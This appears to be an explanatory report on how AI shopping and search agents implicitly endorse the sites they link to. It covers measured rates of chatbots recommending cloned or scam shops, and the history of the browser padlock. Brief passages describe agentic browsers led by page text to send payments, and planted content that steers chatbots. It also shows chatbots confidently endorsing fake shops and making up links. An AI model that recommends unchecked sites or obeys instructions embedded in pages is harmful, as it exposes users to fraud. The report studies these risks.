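# How AI agents should convey the trustworthiness of the sources they send users to

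## What does an AI agent vouch for when it gives someone a link?

An AI agent is an AI system that searches the web for a person and then recommends websites, cites them or carries out tasks on them. Examples include chat assistants with web search, such as ChatGPT, and agentic browsers, such as Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome, which can click links and fill in forms as well as read pages. Before agents, people mostly chose websites themselves from a list of search results, with some help from signs in the browser, but agents now do much of the choosing. When an agent gives a user a link, the user may well conclude that the site is fit to use. Any part of an agent's output that leads a user to that conclusion is an endorsement, whether or not the developer meant it as one.

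### From a question to a payment

Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT where to buy a handbag from Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and bag brand. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes most of what follows. ChatGPT interprets the question using context such as the shopper's saved preferences. It draws on prices and product descriptions from merchants and data providers, other web content, and answers it generated before looking at any new search results. The shopper then sees products with pictures, details and links. Selecting a product may open a list of merchants, which ChatGPT ranks by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the item's maker or main seller. The shopper taps a merchant, arrives at a checkout page and enters a card number.

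Someone running the same search by hand would have scrolled through a page of competing results. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) presents skipping that step as a benefit, with fewer tabs and faster decisions, and for most purchases it probably is. But the page of results also gave shoppers a rough check on each shop. A shop with a strange address looks stranger beside the brand's own site and a few department stores. If the agent shows only two or three merchants, the user has fewer to compare, so an odd one is harder to notice.

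Users also pay less attention to a link's address in a chat. A search result usually includes the domain, the part of a web address that someone registers and controls, such as example.com. In a chat, the link may appear only as a product picture or a shop's name. The user can still read the address after clicking, but the link may open in a browser window inside the chat app, as OpenAI describes for shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify. The app's developer decides how much of the address that window shows.

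Browsers also have their own signals. A passive indicator, such as the padlock beside the address, appears without interrupting the user. An active warning, such as a full-page notice about a suspected scam, stops the user until they choose whether to continue. The user sees neither while the agent fetches and compares pages, because the user doesn't have those pages open. If the user then opens the shop's site in an ordinary browser, the browser's warnings still work, but they appear after the user has chosen the shop.

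For now, users often pay on the merchant's own site. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the first version of Instant Checkout, its feature for paying inside the chat, had not been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. But *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) describes a possible web in which the user states a goal, the agent calls the service through an interface built for agents, and people no longer need to visit individual websites. The user would then have no address or padlock to check.

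### What a bare link implies

Philosophers of language have a standard account of how an answer can convey more than its words. Blome-Tillmann, in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, explains it with an example from the philosopher H.P. Grice. A driver asks where to get petrol, and someone replies that there is a garage around the corner. The reply asserts only that the garage exists. But the driver assumes that the speaker is trying to help, and the reply would be useless if the garage were shut or had no petrol. Since the speaker has done nothing to suggest otherwise, the driver can reasonably conclude that the garage is open and sells petrol. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature.

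A link in reply to "where can I buy this bag?" works in much the same way. The agent may have asserted nothing about the shop, but the link implies that the shop is genuine, because a link to a fake one would be a useless answer. Rewording changes little, because this kind of implicature depends more on context than on wording. For example, "This site stocks it" suggests roughly the same thing as a link with no comment.

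Explicitly cancelling the suggestion does make a difference. The speaker in Grice's example could have added that the garage is closed at this hour, and an agent can add that it could not confirm who runs the shop. Context can also cancel the suggestion. If a user asks for examples of sites that imitate a brand, nobody would take the links as places to shop.

Users can infer an endorsement from a bare link even if, as a strict reader of Grice might object, a language model means nothing by its words and so implicates nothing. They need only assume that the answer is an attempt to help, so the objection matters little for their safety. A more serious limit is that Grice offered a rational reconstruction and, as Blome-Tillmann notes, did not claim that hearers really reason in these steps. The argument therefore supports the view that it is reasonable to read a bare link as an endorsement,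 but experiments are needed to find out how many users do so.

OpenAI uses a help page to disclaim some of what its shopping answers imply. It explains there that labels such as "Budget-friendly" are neither guarantees nor verified statements, and that it does not verify reviews and ratings. A shopper who reads only the answer sees the label and may never see the disclaimer.

Web publishers faced a similar problem long before AI agents did, and HTML, the language of web pages, has a "nofollow" marking for links. *NEW RELATION REQUEST* (2010), a message on an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, defines the marking as a sign that a page's author or publisher does not endorse the linked document. In *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a discussion at W3C, the web's main standards body, one participant suggested it as a loose precedent for agents.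 The marking would not help a user much, because it sits in the page's code and the link looks the same on the screen.

Under US securities law, a link can also count as an endorsement. In 2008 guidance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed that its antifraud rules cover hyperlinks from company websites. Mondaq's *SEC guidance on the use of company web sites* summarises two theories under which a company can be liable for linked material: "entanglement", if the company helped prepare it, and "adoption", if the company explicitly or implicitly endorsed it. These rules concern what companies tell investors and don't settle anything about AI agents, but they show a regulator accepting that a link can imply approval.

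### Five claims inside the word "trustworthy"

If an agent can endorse a site by linking to it, it matters what exactly the agent is endorsing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* points out that people usually trust someone to do a particular thing and rarely trust anyone completely. The word "trustworthy" lumps together at least five such things when applied to websites.

**Encryption protects the connection.** HTTPS encrypts data on its way to a site. It doesn't show whether the site is honest, although many users took the padlock as a sign of a safe site. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file showing that whoever runs the site controls its domain. Some certificates also name the company behind the site. Organisations that browsers trust, called certificate authorities, issue these files. For the simplest type, the applicant only has to prove control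 of the domain, for instance by answering an email or publishing a code in the domain's records. Automated systems can do this in less than a minute, often for free.

**The site belongs to its claimed owner.** A basic certificate confirms that whoever runs a site controls its domain, but not that the domain belongs to, for example, the retailer Russell & Bromley. Checking that requires provenance, the record of where a site, document or claim came from and who is responsible for it.

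**The operator deals honestly.** A shop can be the business it claims to be and still mislead its customers. Which?'s *The shopping sites that are misleading customers* describes a buyer who wanted to return items to the shop Sylvia and Grace. The shop's website had not said that buyers had to pay to send returns to China. The shop offered a 20% refund if the buyer kept the goods, then raised the offer in steps to 80% as the buyer kept refusing.

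**The content is accurate.** Even honest operators publish mistakes and let pages go out of date. A genuine retailer may still list a bag that sold out last week.

**The site suits the user's purpose.** An honest shop with accurate pages is still the wrong answer if it does not deliver to the user's country. Only this claim depends on who is asking and why, so an agent cannot settle it once for all users.

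A cloned shop shows that some of these claims can be true of a link while others are false. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that fake shops turn up in AI answers. National Trading Standards' *'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* lists several that a British scam-checking service found. Some had domains that added a word such as "officials" or "london" to Russell & Bromley's name, and another misspelled the name of the homeware chain Dunelm. These are lookalike sites, built to be mistaken for another organisation's site.

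| Claim | Does a cloned shop meet it? |
|---|---|
| Encryption protects the connection | It easily can. The criminals control the domain, and a basic certificate requires nothing more. |
| The site belongs to whom it says | No. It has the brand's name and look, but somebody else owns the domain. |
| The operator deals honestly | No. It takes payment for goods that never arrive. |
| The content is accurate | In part. Copied photos and descriptions may be correct, while the offer to sell is false. |
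| The site suits this purpose | No. The shopper wanted a bag. |

An agent that called such a site "secure" could be right about its encryption, but the shopper, who asked where to buy a bag, would take the word to mean much more. The five claims are also not fully independent. A site that impersonates a brand is almost certainly dishonest, so failing an identity check is strong evidence that a site won't deal honestly, while passing one is much weaker evidence that it will, as the Sylvia and Grace customer found out.

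### Citing, recommending and acting

Which of the claims matter most depends on what the agent does with the site.

When an agent cites a page as evidence, the user may never open it. Suppose the shopper asks whether the bag is real leather, and the agent says yes and links to a product page. The user relies on the page being accurate and on the agent reporting it correctly. Who published the page also matters, since a statement from the maker is stronger evidence than one from an anonymous blog, but the site's returns policy hardly matters.

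A user who follows an agent's recommendation to a shop's site will probably hand over money or personal details there. The user relies on the agent having found the real shop, an honest one, and one that suits the request. The user can still read the address and look around before paying, and OpenAI relies on this step. On its help page, it tells shoppers to confirm the final price, availability and returns policy with the merchant. OpenAI also states that its shopping research feature avoids low-quality or spammy sites, and advises users to visit the merchant's site for the most accurate details. This advice is sensible for prices, but it doesn't protect a shopper whose link leads to a clone of the real shop, because the clone can show whatever details the shopper hopes to find.

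When an agent acts on a site, it takes that step away unless it stops to ask. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes agentic browsers that click, fill in forms and move between sites, often while the user is logged in. The user then relies on all five claims at once and on the agent's own conduct. Text on a page can lead an agent to send a payment, for example. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority on behalf of content that has none. Many pages also carry material from third parties, so acting can be risky even on an honest shop's site. One participant in the W3C discussion remarked that people trust browsers to act for them, but that browsers are deterministic and agents are "a different thing".

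In practice, the three acts are hard to keep apart. An agent may cite a page only as a source for the price of a bag. A shopper may still treat the citation as a recommendation and buy the bag there, even if the link is labelled "source".

### Why too little reliance is also an error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever is trusted. Ideally the two match, so that people trust all those who deserve it and no one else. The research on trust therefore does not support simply making users more suspicious of whatever agents give them. Some philosophers would not call a user's attitude to a machine trust. On Annette Baier's view, a person can betray someone, while a broken alarm clock can only disappoint. Whatever the attitude is called, it still needs to match what the machine deserves.

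Engineers reached a similar position by studying accidents. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and describes failures from relying on automation too much and too little, usually called misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours as the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and risked losing the benefits of automation. A shopper relies too much on an agent by paying a cloned shop because ChatGPT listed it, and too little by dismissing a correct warning or by rejecting the brand's real site and finding a worse one by hand.

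Lee and See also describe two properties of trust that apply well to agents. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function. A user whose trust is specific might accept an agent's summary of a product review but still check the agent's choice of shop.

Users can make such distinctions only if the agent gives them enough information. Its stated confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often its statements prove right. If an agent describes a hundred shops as 90% likely to be genuine, about ninety of them should be. When it uses the same confident tone for all hundred, the user cannot tell which ten to check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement among researchers that people usually over-rely on AI without intending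 to, because they have mistaken expectations of the system. Telling users to be careful does not correct those expectations.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. It describes a user who accepts everything as merely complying, even if the agent is nearly always right. With such an agent, accepting everything works well on average and saves a lot of time, and it is fine for choosing between two recipe sites. But when one wrong link can cost someone the price of a handbag and expose their card details, a user who accepts everything has no protection in the one case where the agent is wrong.

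## How often do AI agents send people to unsafe or unreliable sites?

In a test of three popular chatbots in September 2026, about one shopping answer in eleven linked to a risky site, and about one in twenty recommended one. The rate varied widely by question and chatbot. Agents also cite poor sources when people ask them for information, although they did well in a recent test on foreign propaganda. Even a low error rate would affect many people. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults whom Which? surveyed in September 2025 used AI to search the web.

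### Risky shops in 6,795 answers

The shopping figures come from Podqi, a software company. Knudsen (2026), in *Studie*, notes that Podqi specialises in protecting brands and that the technology site The Verge first reported its study. According to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock, Stüssy and Le Creuset. It asked for online shops, alternative sellers and the companies' regional sites. Landymore reports that one question was whether the brand shipped internationally. Podqi collected 6,795 answers over two rounds, or 45 per brand.

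Podqi classed a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or sat on an abandoned domain. An abandoned domain may be empty when a shopper first opens it, but a criminal can later take it over and set up a fake shop, which the chatbot's old answer then links to. Podqi counted every answer that contained a risky address, even if the address appeared only in a warning.

By that measure, Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The overall figure was about 9%. The table breaks down the answers that showed risky sites by what the chatbot told the user about the site. The last column multiplies Podqi's percentages by the overall 9%.

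| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of answers showing one | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | about 5% |
| Showed it without comment | 34% | about 3% |
| Warned the user about it | 9% | just under 1% |

A link without comment implies that the shop is genuine, so about 8% of all answers endorsed a risky site at least implicitly. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that showed such a site, but about 6% of all its answers still showed one without a warning.

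Some of the endorsements were emphatic. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that when a user asked where to buy Stüssy clothing, Perplexity misidentified us-stussy.com as the brand's official site and called it "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". The real address is stussy.com. A shopper who had never bought from Stüssy would have had little reason to doubt the answer, since many real companies put "us" in the address of their American shop.

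A risk of a few percent per answer also adds up over repeated use. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of recommending a risky site, someone who asked ten such questions would have about a 40% chance of being recommended at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Real shoppers probably ask a different mix of questions from Podqi's, though, and the mix greatly affects the overall risk. Questions about international delivery and local versions of a site produced risky addresses in 16% of answers. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. The risk is therefore lower than the overall figure for someone who asks where to buy Birkenstock sandals in their own country, and higher for someone looking for the Australian site of a small clothing label.

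Podqi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells brand protection and benefits when brands worry about impostors. It chose the brands, the questions and a fairly broad definition of risk, which puts a dead domain in the same category as a shop that steals card numbers. The Stüssy answer is still wrong, but these are reasons to treat 9% as a rough figure for one set of questions.

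The figure is less precise than it would be with 6,795 unrelated questions, because a fake shop that ranks well for one brand can turn up in many of the 45 answers about that brand.

Antipov reports that the rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, though both took place in September. The developers may have removed some sites, or some of the fake shops may have closed. Chatbots also often change their answers, so chance may have played a part. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that when the marketing agency Fractl asked for recommendations twice in the same words, about half of the suggested brands changed. In response to Podqi's findings, Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and conceded that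 no system is perfectly accurate.

A second figure from the same company is twice as high. Focal News, retelling a CBS News report, says more than 18% of the chatbots' answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". Neither account explains the difference, but the higher figure may include links that no longer worked and pages that a chatbot used as sources without offering them as shops.

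Rates are much higher under an even wider definition of an unsafe site. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* found that chatbots recommended gambling sites without a European licence in three quarters of replies. Such a casino may be the company it claims to be, and Podqi would not necessarily have counted it. But its customers have weaker legal protection than those of a licensed casino, and a chatbot that calls it "secure and fast" does not warn them of this.

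All of these figures describe what chatbots wrote. They don't measure how many people followed the links or lost money, and Podqi used prepared questions instead of observing real purchases. Letting the agent pay adds a further risk. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in more than a third of their shopping trips.

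### Cases outside the tests

Real cases can show that harm happens, but not how often. In June 2026, for example, the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending cloned Russell & Bromley shops. Landymore explains in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that the retailer had gone into administration, a British insolvency procedure, that January. The clothing chain Next absorbed it, and the official website disappeared. People kept looking for the brand, and ChatGPT offered the clones when someone asked for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags".

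Russell & Bromley's official shop no longer existed, so the request had no good answer of the kind the shopper expected. A careful agent would have said so. ChatGPT instead gave the usual list of places to buy the bags, and the only sites that still looked like Russell & Bromley's own belonged to criminals.

The security company ESET has looked at a much larger set of ChatGPT answers. ESET New Zealand's September press release, *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), covers 30 days of data that the company's products collected worldwide. ESET's researchers found links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages in ChatGPT's output, as well as malicious code. Many of the addresses were already on ESET's blocklist of sites known to be dangerous.

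ESET describes these links as routine but does not publish how many links it examined, so nobody can work out what share were dangerous. Its data also includes links to potentially unwanted applications, which may be more of a nuisance than a means of theft, and scripts that ChatGPT wrote itself as well as scripts it pointed to. Some of the detections could come from people who had asked ChatGPT whether a suspicious address was safe. ESET sells security software, so like Podqi it gains from public concern. Still, its data shows that ChatGPT gave out addresses that a security company had already identified as dangerous.

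The largest loss blamed on a chatbot's link in these reports is about $2.1 million, and only the victim's word connects it to ChatGPT. InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency holder who gives his name as Alex. He says he asked ChatGPT where to exchange one form of a digital token for another and received a link that looked like the service he wanted. He connected his wallet to the site and approved a transaction.

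The transaction gave the site's operators unlimited permission to move Alex's tokens. Within seconds they transferred about 1.9 million FXRP, a cryptocurrency token. CNews' *Русскоязычный пользователь потерял $2 миллиона, перейдя по ссылке в ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the theft happened on 12 June 2026 and that Alex says he asked his question in Russian.

An investigator who goes by the name VAL traced some of the money through several wallets and into other currencies, which is good evidence that a theft took place, but there is much less evidence about where the link came from. After the case became public, VAL asked ChatGPT the question in several languages and did not get the dangerous link. OpenAI might have removed it by then, the answer might have changed on its own, or the victim might misremember how he reached the site. РАПСИ's *МВД рассказало о хищении 180 млн руб из-за выданного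 ChatGPT сайта мошенников* (2026) reports that Russia's Interior Ministry also described the case, but the ministry did so several days after the story appeared in the press and may have been repeating it.

### How a bad link gets into an answer

A language model can write a web address from what it learned in training or copy one from web search results, and these two methods fail in different ways.

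When a model writes an address from memory, it produces text that resembles the addresses it has seen. Many companies use their name followed by ".com", and many regional shops add a country code, so a model can easily write an address that looks right but doesn't exist. Podqi's chatbots sometimes mentioned regional shops for brands that never had any.

In 2025 the internet security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' sites and received 131 hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a site. The brands did not control 34% of these hostnames. Most of the wrong ones led to domains that were unregistered or inactive, so a criminal could have bought some of them and waited for visitors. Those models are now several generations old, so the 34% figure is weak evidence about current agents, but an agent that gives an address without looking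 it up could still make the same mistake.

A model's knowledge of companies also goes out of date, because shops close, merge and move to new domains after its training data was written. A model that finished training in 2025 would still describe Russell & Bromley as a working retailer. If somebody else registers a closed shop's abandoned domain, the address the model learned leads to a stranger's site.

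Searching the web solves part of the problem, because the agent can see which pages exist today. But a search returns the pages that best match the request, and sometimes the best match is an impostor. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for the Canadian site of a small American brand that has no Canadian shop. A fake shop that puts the brand's name next to "Canada" matches the request very well and has few competitors, because the brand has no matching page of its own.

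This explanation fits Podqi's results, which showed higher rates of risky links for regional questions and small brands. Regional questions often ask for something that does not exist. People have written less about small brands, so fewer news stories, reviews and links support their official pages. The Russell & Bromley clones benefited from the same kind of gap when the official site disappeared.

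Impostors can also fill these gaps faster than before. Spokeo, a company that collects public data, had identified 65 online shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November 2026, according to Focal News. Its co-founder, Harrison Tang, told CBS News that platforms try not to send people to such shops but struggle to keep up with the number of new ones. AI tools have cut the time it takes to build a convincing copy from days or weeks to hours.

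People can also plant content so that agents will repeat it. An agent that combines several web pages may give a confident article by an unknown author as much weight as a company's own statement. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, tested this with an invented brand, Xarumei. Ahrefs asked chatbots about the brand before planting anything. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions properly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Ahrefs then published false accounts of the brand, and several chatbots relied on a planted article over the brand's official page.

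Fractl's test had a similar result. The agency invented a company, and some models recommended it in as many as 100% of runs. That is the highest rate in the test, not an average, but it shows that an agent can recommend a business without doing anything a person would call checking. Ahrefs and Fractl both work in marketing and have clients who want to know how to influence chatbots, so they have an interest in showing that it can be done.

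Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that planted content might also explain the Russell & Bromley clones, and that it had got into ChatGPT's training data. That is possible, but ChatGPT could also have found the clones through an ordinary web search. A developer can drop a page from an agent's search results at once, while something a model learned in training may stay until the company trains a new model. A fall in the rate from 12% to 7% within a month is therefore easier to explain if many of the bad links came from search.

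### When people want information instead of a shop

For someone who wants information, a poor source is a bigger risk than a fraudulent one. In a 2026 study of a public referendum service, reviewers flagged a source in more than a third of the answers that used web search. That is several times Podqi's 9%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because reviewers can flag a source for much milder reasons than fraud. An answer can also be correct even if one of its sources is weak.

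In an earlier test, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from articles by 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article and its publisher and supply the correct web address. According to techbetter's summary, *AI search engines are mostly wrong*, the tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time.

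The kinds of error matter more today than the percentages, since the developers have replaced the 2025 versions. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites instead of the originals. Even if the wording is the same, a reader of a copy can't see who is responsible for it or whether the publisher has since corrected the story. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Licensing deals with AI companies did not guarantee publishers accurate citations.

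A test from August 2026 gives a better impression of chatbots. The US public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, to see how chatbots handled foreign propaganda. One question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", assumed something false. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that every chatbot pointed this out, as did Google's AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results. Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time.

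Agents may have done well on propaganda and badly on shops because corrections are easier to find for propaganda. When a false story about a war spreads widely, journalists and fact-checkers write about it, and an agent can find their corrections by searching. A fake Canadian shop that opened last week probably has no such coverage. If this explanation is right, agents should do best on false claims that many people have already examined and worst on obscure sites, which users also know the least about.

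The test also measured only whether chatbots debunked a false story, and a chatbot can do that while citing a poor page. About a quarter of the answers failed to debunk the story, which is a lot for someone who doesn't know that their question contains a mistake.

### Is ordinary search any safer?

People who don't ask an agent will mostly use a search engine, and search engines send people to fake shops too. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) describes a Google search for the Italian hair care brand Davines in which the top sponsored result was a shop that was probably fake. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

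Podqi's figures can't show whether agents are more dangerous than search engines, because the published results cover three chatbots and no ordinary search engine. The Tow Center's test comes closer to a comparison. Its researchers deliberately chose excerpts that, when pasted into Google, returned the original article within the first three results. A person using Google could therefore have found the source easily, while the AI tools mostly got it wrong. But because the excerpts were chosen so that Google would do well, the test doesn't show how often search fails on other questions.

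Chatbots may handle propaganda better than people using traditional search engines do. Michigan Public quoted one commentator who said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three quarters of a class got questions about propaganda right with a traditional search engine. That is an experienced guess about students, not a measurement, but people make mistakes with search results too. For example, a reader can open the first page that confirms a false story and stop there.

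A fairer way to compare AI agents with search engines would be to randomly assign shoppers to one or the other, give both groups the same shopping tasks, and count how many people in each were about to pay a fake shop. Counting risky links isn't enough, because a page of ten search results has more chances to include a fake shop than an answer with two or three links, but it also makes the fake easier to spot.

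## Why did the browser padlock mislead people?

The padlock in a browser's address bar meant that HTTPS was protecting the connection to a site, but most users thought it meant more. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people for *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), and only 11% took the icon to mean a secure connection and nothing else. The mistake did little harm while few criminals used HTTPS. Once nearly all fake sites had padlocks, the icon falsely reassured their visitors, and in 2023 Google replaced it in Chrome.

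### What the padlock certified

Browsers have shown a padlock on HTTPS sites since the early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site's certificate matched its domain. This kept anyone else on the network from reading or changing the data in transit, but a fake copy of an online shop could meet both conditions.

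For years the padlock was still a fairly good clue that a site was honest, more or less by accident. Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) explain in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* that a valid certificate used to be too difficult for a typical phishing site to get. (A phishing site imitates a bank, shop or other organisation to collect passwords or card details.) The security company PhishLabs found that less than 1% of phishing sites used HTTPS in 2015. Most honest sites also lacked HTTPS. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it.

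Browser makers then pushed the whole web towards HTTPS, and certificates became cheap or free. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that people opened in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Criminals benefited from these changes too. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds half of phishing sites now use SSL protection* (2018) reports that PhishLabs' figure for the share of phishing sites using HTTPS rose to nearly a quarter in the third quarter of 2017 and to 49% a year later. PhishLabs' figure reached 82.7% in early 2021.

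An impostor can get a free padlock in several ways. The simplest is to register a lookalike domain and request a free certificate for it. Criminals also break into honest sites and put their own pages there, and PhishLabs noted that the spread of HTTPS gave them more encrypted sites to break into. Others use free website builders, which can supply the certificate. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned phishing pages 33,387 times between April and August 2026, and 45% of the scans were of pages on free hosting.

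### How much a padlock tells a shopper now

A sign is informative only if honest sites show it more often than fake ones do, or less often. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which says how far the sign should change someone's mind:

odds that the site is honest, after seeing the padlock = odds before × (share of honest sites with a padlock ÷ share of fake sites with one)

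Çolhak and colleagues obtained encryption data for 98.6% of their scans of ordinary sites and 95.4% of their scans of phishing sites, a ratio of about 1.03. Suppose that one link in twenty leads to a fake shop, close to the share of answers in which Podqi's chatbots recommended a risky site. A padlock then raises the odds that a link leads to a real shop from 19:1 to about 19.6:1, and the chance that the shop is fake falls from 5% to 4.8%.

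| | Around 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sites with HTTPS | 14% | 98.6% |
| Phishing sites with HTTPS | 1% | 95.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 14 | 1.03 |
| Chance that a site is fake, before looking | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it is fake, given a padlock | 0.4% | 4.8% |

The 2015 figures are rough because they combine a 2013 count of popular sites with a later count of phishing sites. The real ratio was probably higher than 14, since more honest sites had adopted HTTPS by 2015 and the phishing figure was below 1%. Shoppers who trusted a site in 2015 because it had a padlock were usually right to trust it, even though they misunderstood what the padlock meant.

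The 2026 figures measure whether a scanner could retrieve encryption data, which is slightly different from whether a user would see a padlock. But a second measurement from the same scans gives the same ratio. Among sites outside free hosting, 97.9% of the ordinary ones and 94.8% of the phishing ones had an open port 443, which HTTPS normally uses.

One recent study seems to contradict this. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) found certificates for only 35% of phishing domains under Denmark's .dk ending, against 88% of popular domains. However, the study relied on a search engine's stored records, which had gaps, instead of visiting the sites. It also found certificates for only about 41% of little-visited domains that were probably honest, so a small honest shop would have looked much like a phishing site in its data.

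Reading the certificate helps only a little. In Çolhak and colleagues' data, Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, had issued 68% of the certificates on phishing sites outside free hosting, but also 38% of those on ordinary sites. Anyone who treated a Let's Encrypt certificate as a bad sign would distrust more than a third of ordinary sites. Pelekoudas and colleagues likewise concluded that no single feature they examined reliably identified phishing.

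### What people thought it meant

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues, who worked at Google, surveyed American adults who used Chrome. At the end of the survey, they showed everyone a padlock and asked what it meant, allowing several answers. While 70% chose the correct answer, that the connection is secure, 74% chose "the website is secure" and 51% thought it was safe to enter data on the site.

The researchers counted 89% of respondents as having misconceptions. About 59% of all respondents knew that the padlock concerned the connection but also expected it to mean something more. The other 30% didn't know this and expected different protection, such as a defence against phishing. Some people who ticked "the website is secure" may have meant it loosely, so 89% may be too high. The 51% who thought it was safe to enter data are more worrying, because that belief could lead someone to give their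 card number to a cloned shop.

Other research suggests that many people are unsure about HTTPS rather than firmly wrong. In *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?*, Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022) asked 12,351 people in 12 countries about eight security topics, including HTTPS, and found a lot of uncertainty but few outright misconceptions across the topics. Someone unsure what a padlock means may still guess when a survey lists possible answers, or feel vaguely reassured when shopping.

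Public advice probably encouraged people to read the padlock too broadly. Internet users had often been told to "look for the lock", which is easy to remember as a test of whether a site is safe. By 2019 the FBI was telling people not to trust a site just because it had a padlock.

### Why removing it was also a problem

Before asking what the padlock meant, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed each respondent a mock-up of an unfamiliar online plant shop. The mock-ups differed only in the address bar, which contained a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon of the kind used for settings, or no icon.

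| Icon in the address bar | Would probably continue with the order |
|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% |
| Neutral icon | 53% |
| None | 50% |

The difference came largely from people who noticed the icon. When the padlock was present, 44% of respondents mentioned it when explaining their judgement of the shop, and 89% of them would have continued, compared with 63% of the rest. When it was absent, about a quarter mentioned that it was missing, and only 17% of them would have continued, compared with 61% of the rest. One respondent noticed the missing padlock but decided that the site "looks nice and expensive".

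These results put browser makers in a difficult position. Keeping the padlock would continue to reassure people on cloned shops, but removing it would make some customers leave honest shops like the one in the mock-up. An earlier survey, *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014), had found a similar effect. A screenshot of a genuine bank page scored 0.71 with the padlock and 0.48 without it.

One possible solution was to put the information in a panel that users click to open, where there is room for words. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed respondents Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure, and asked again whether they would continue with the order. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, 78% now said they would, up from 21% with the neutral icon and 17% with no icon. Among those who had noticed the padlock, the share rose from 89% to 94%.

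The panel's statement was accurate, but people treated it as a reason to buy from a shop they didn't know. The researchers took this as a reason to make the panel easier to find. That would help honest shops, but a cloned shop with a certificate would get the same panel. Many desktop users chose the certificate entry as helpful, although their comments suggested they knew only that it had something to do with security. The survey did not test whether the panel corrected anyone's idea of what HTTPS protects, but the extra detail did not make people more cautious.

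### What people did in the laboratory

People may behave differently during a real task than they say they would in a survey. Two experiments from the 2000s suggest that many users paid the padlock little attention.

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 people real and fake sites and asked them to pick out the fakes. The best fake copied the Bank of the West's site at an address that replaced the "w" in "west" with two v's. It fooled 20 of the 22. Fifteen participants said they never noticed the browser's padlock or paid attention to it. Some gave more weight to a picture of a padlock inside the page, which any site owner can add, than to the browser's own.

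Participants also rejected legitimate sites. A genuine page from the broker Etrade used HTTPS but had a plain design and another company's domain, and 77% judged it fake. They were relying on how a page looked, which criminals can also copy.

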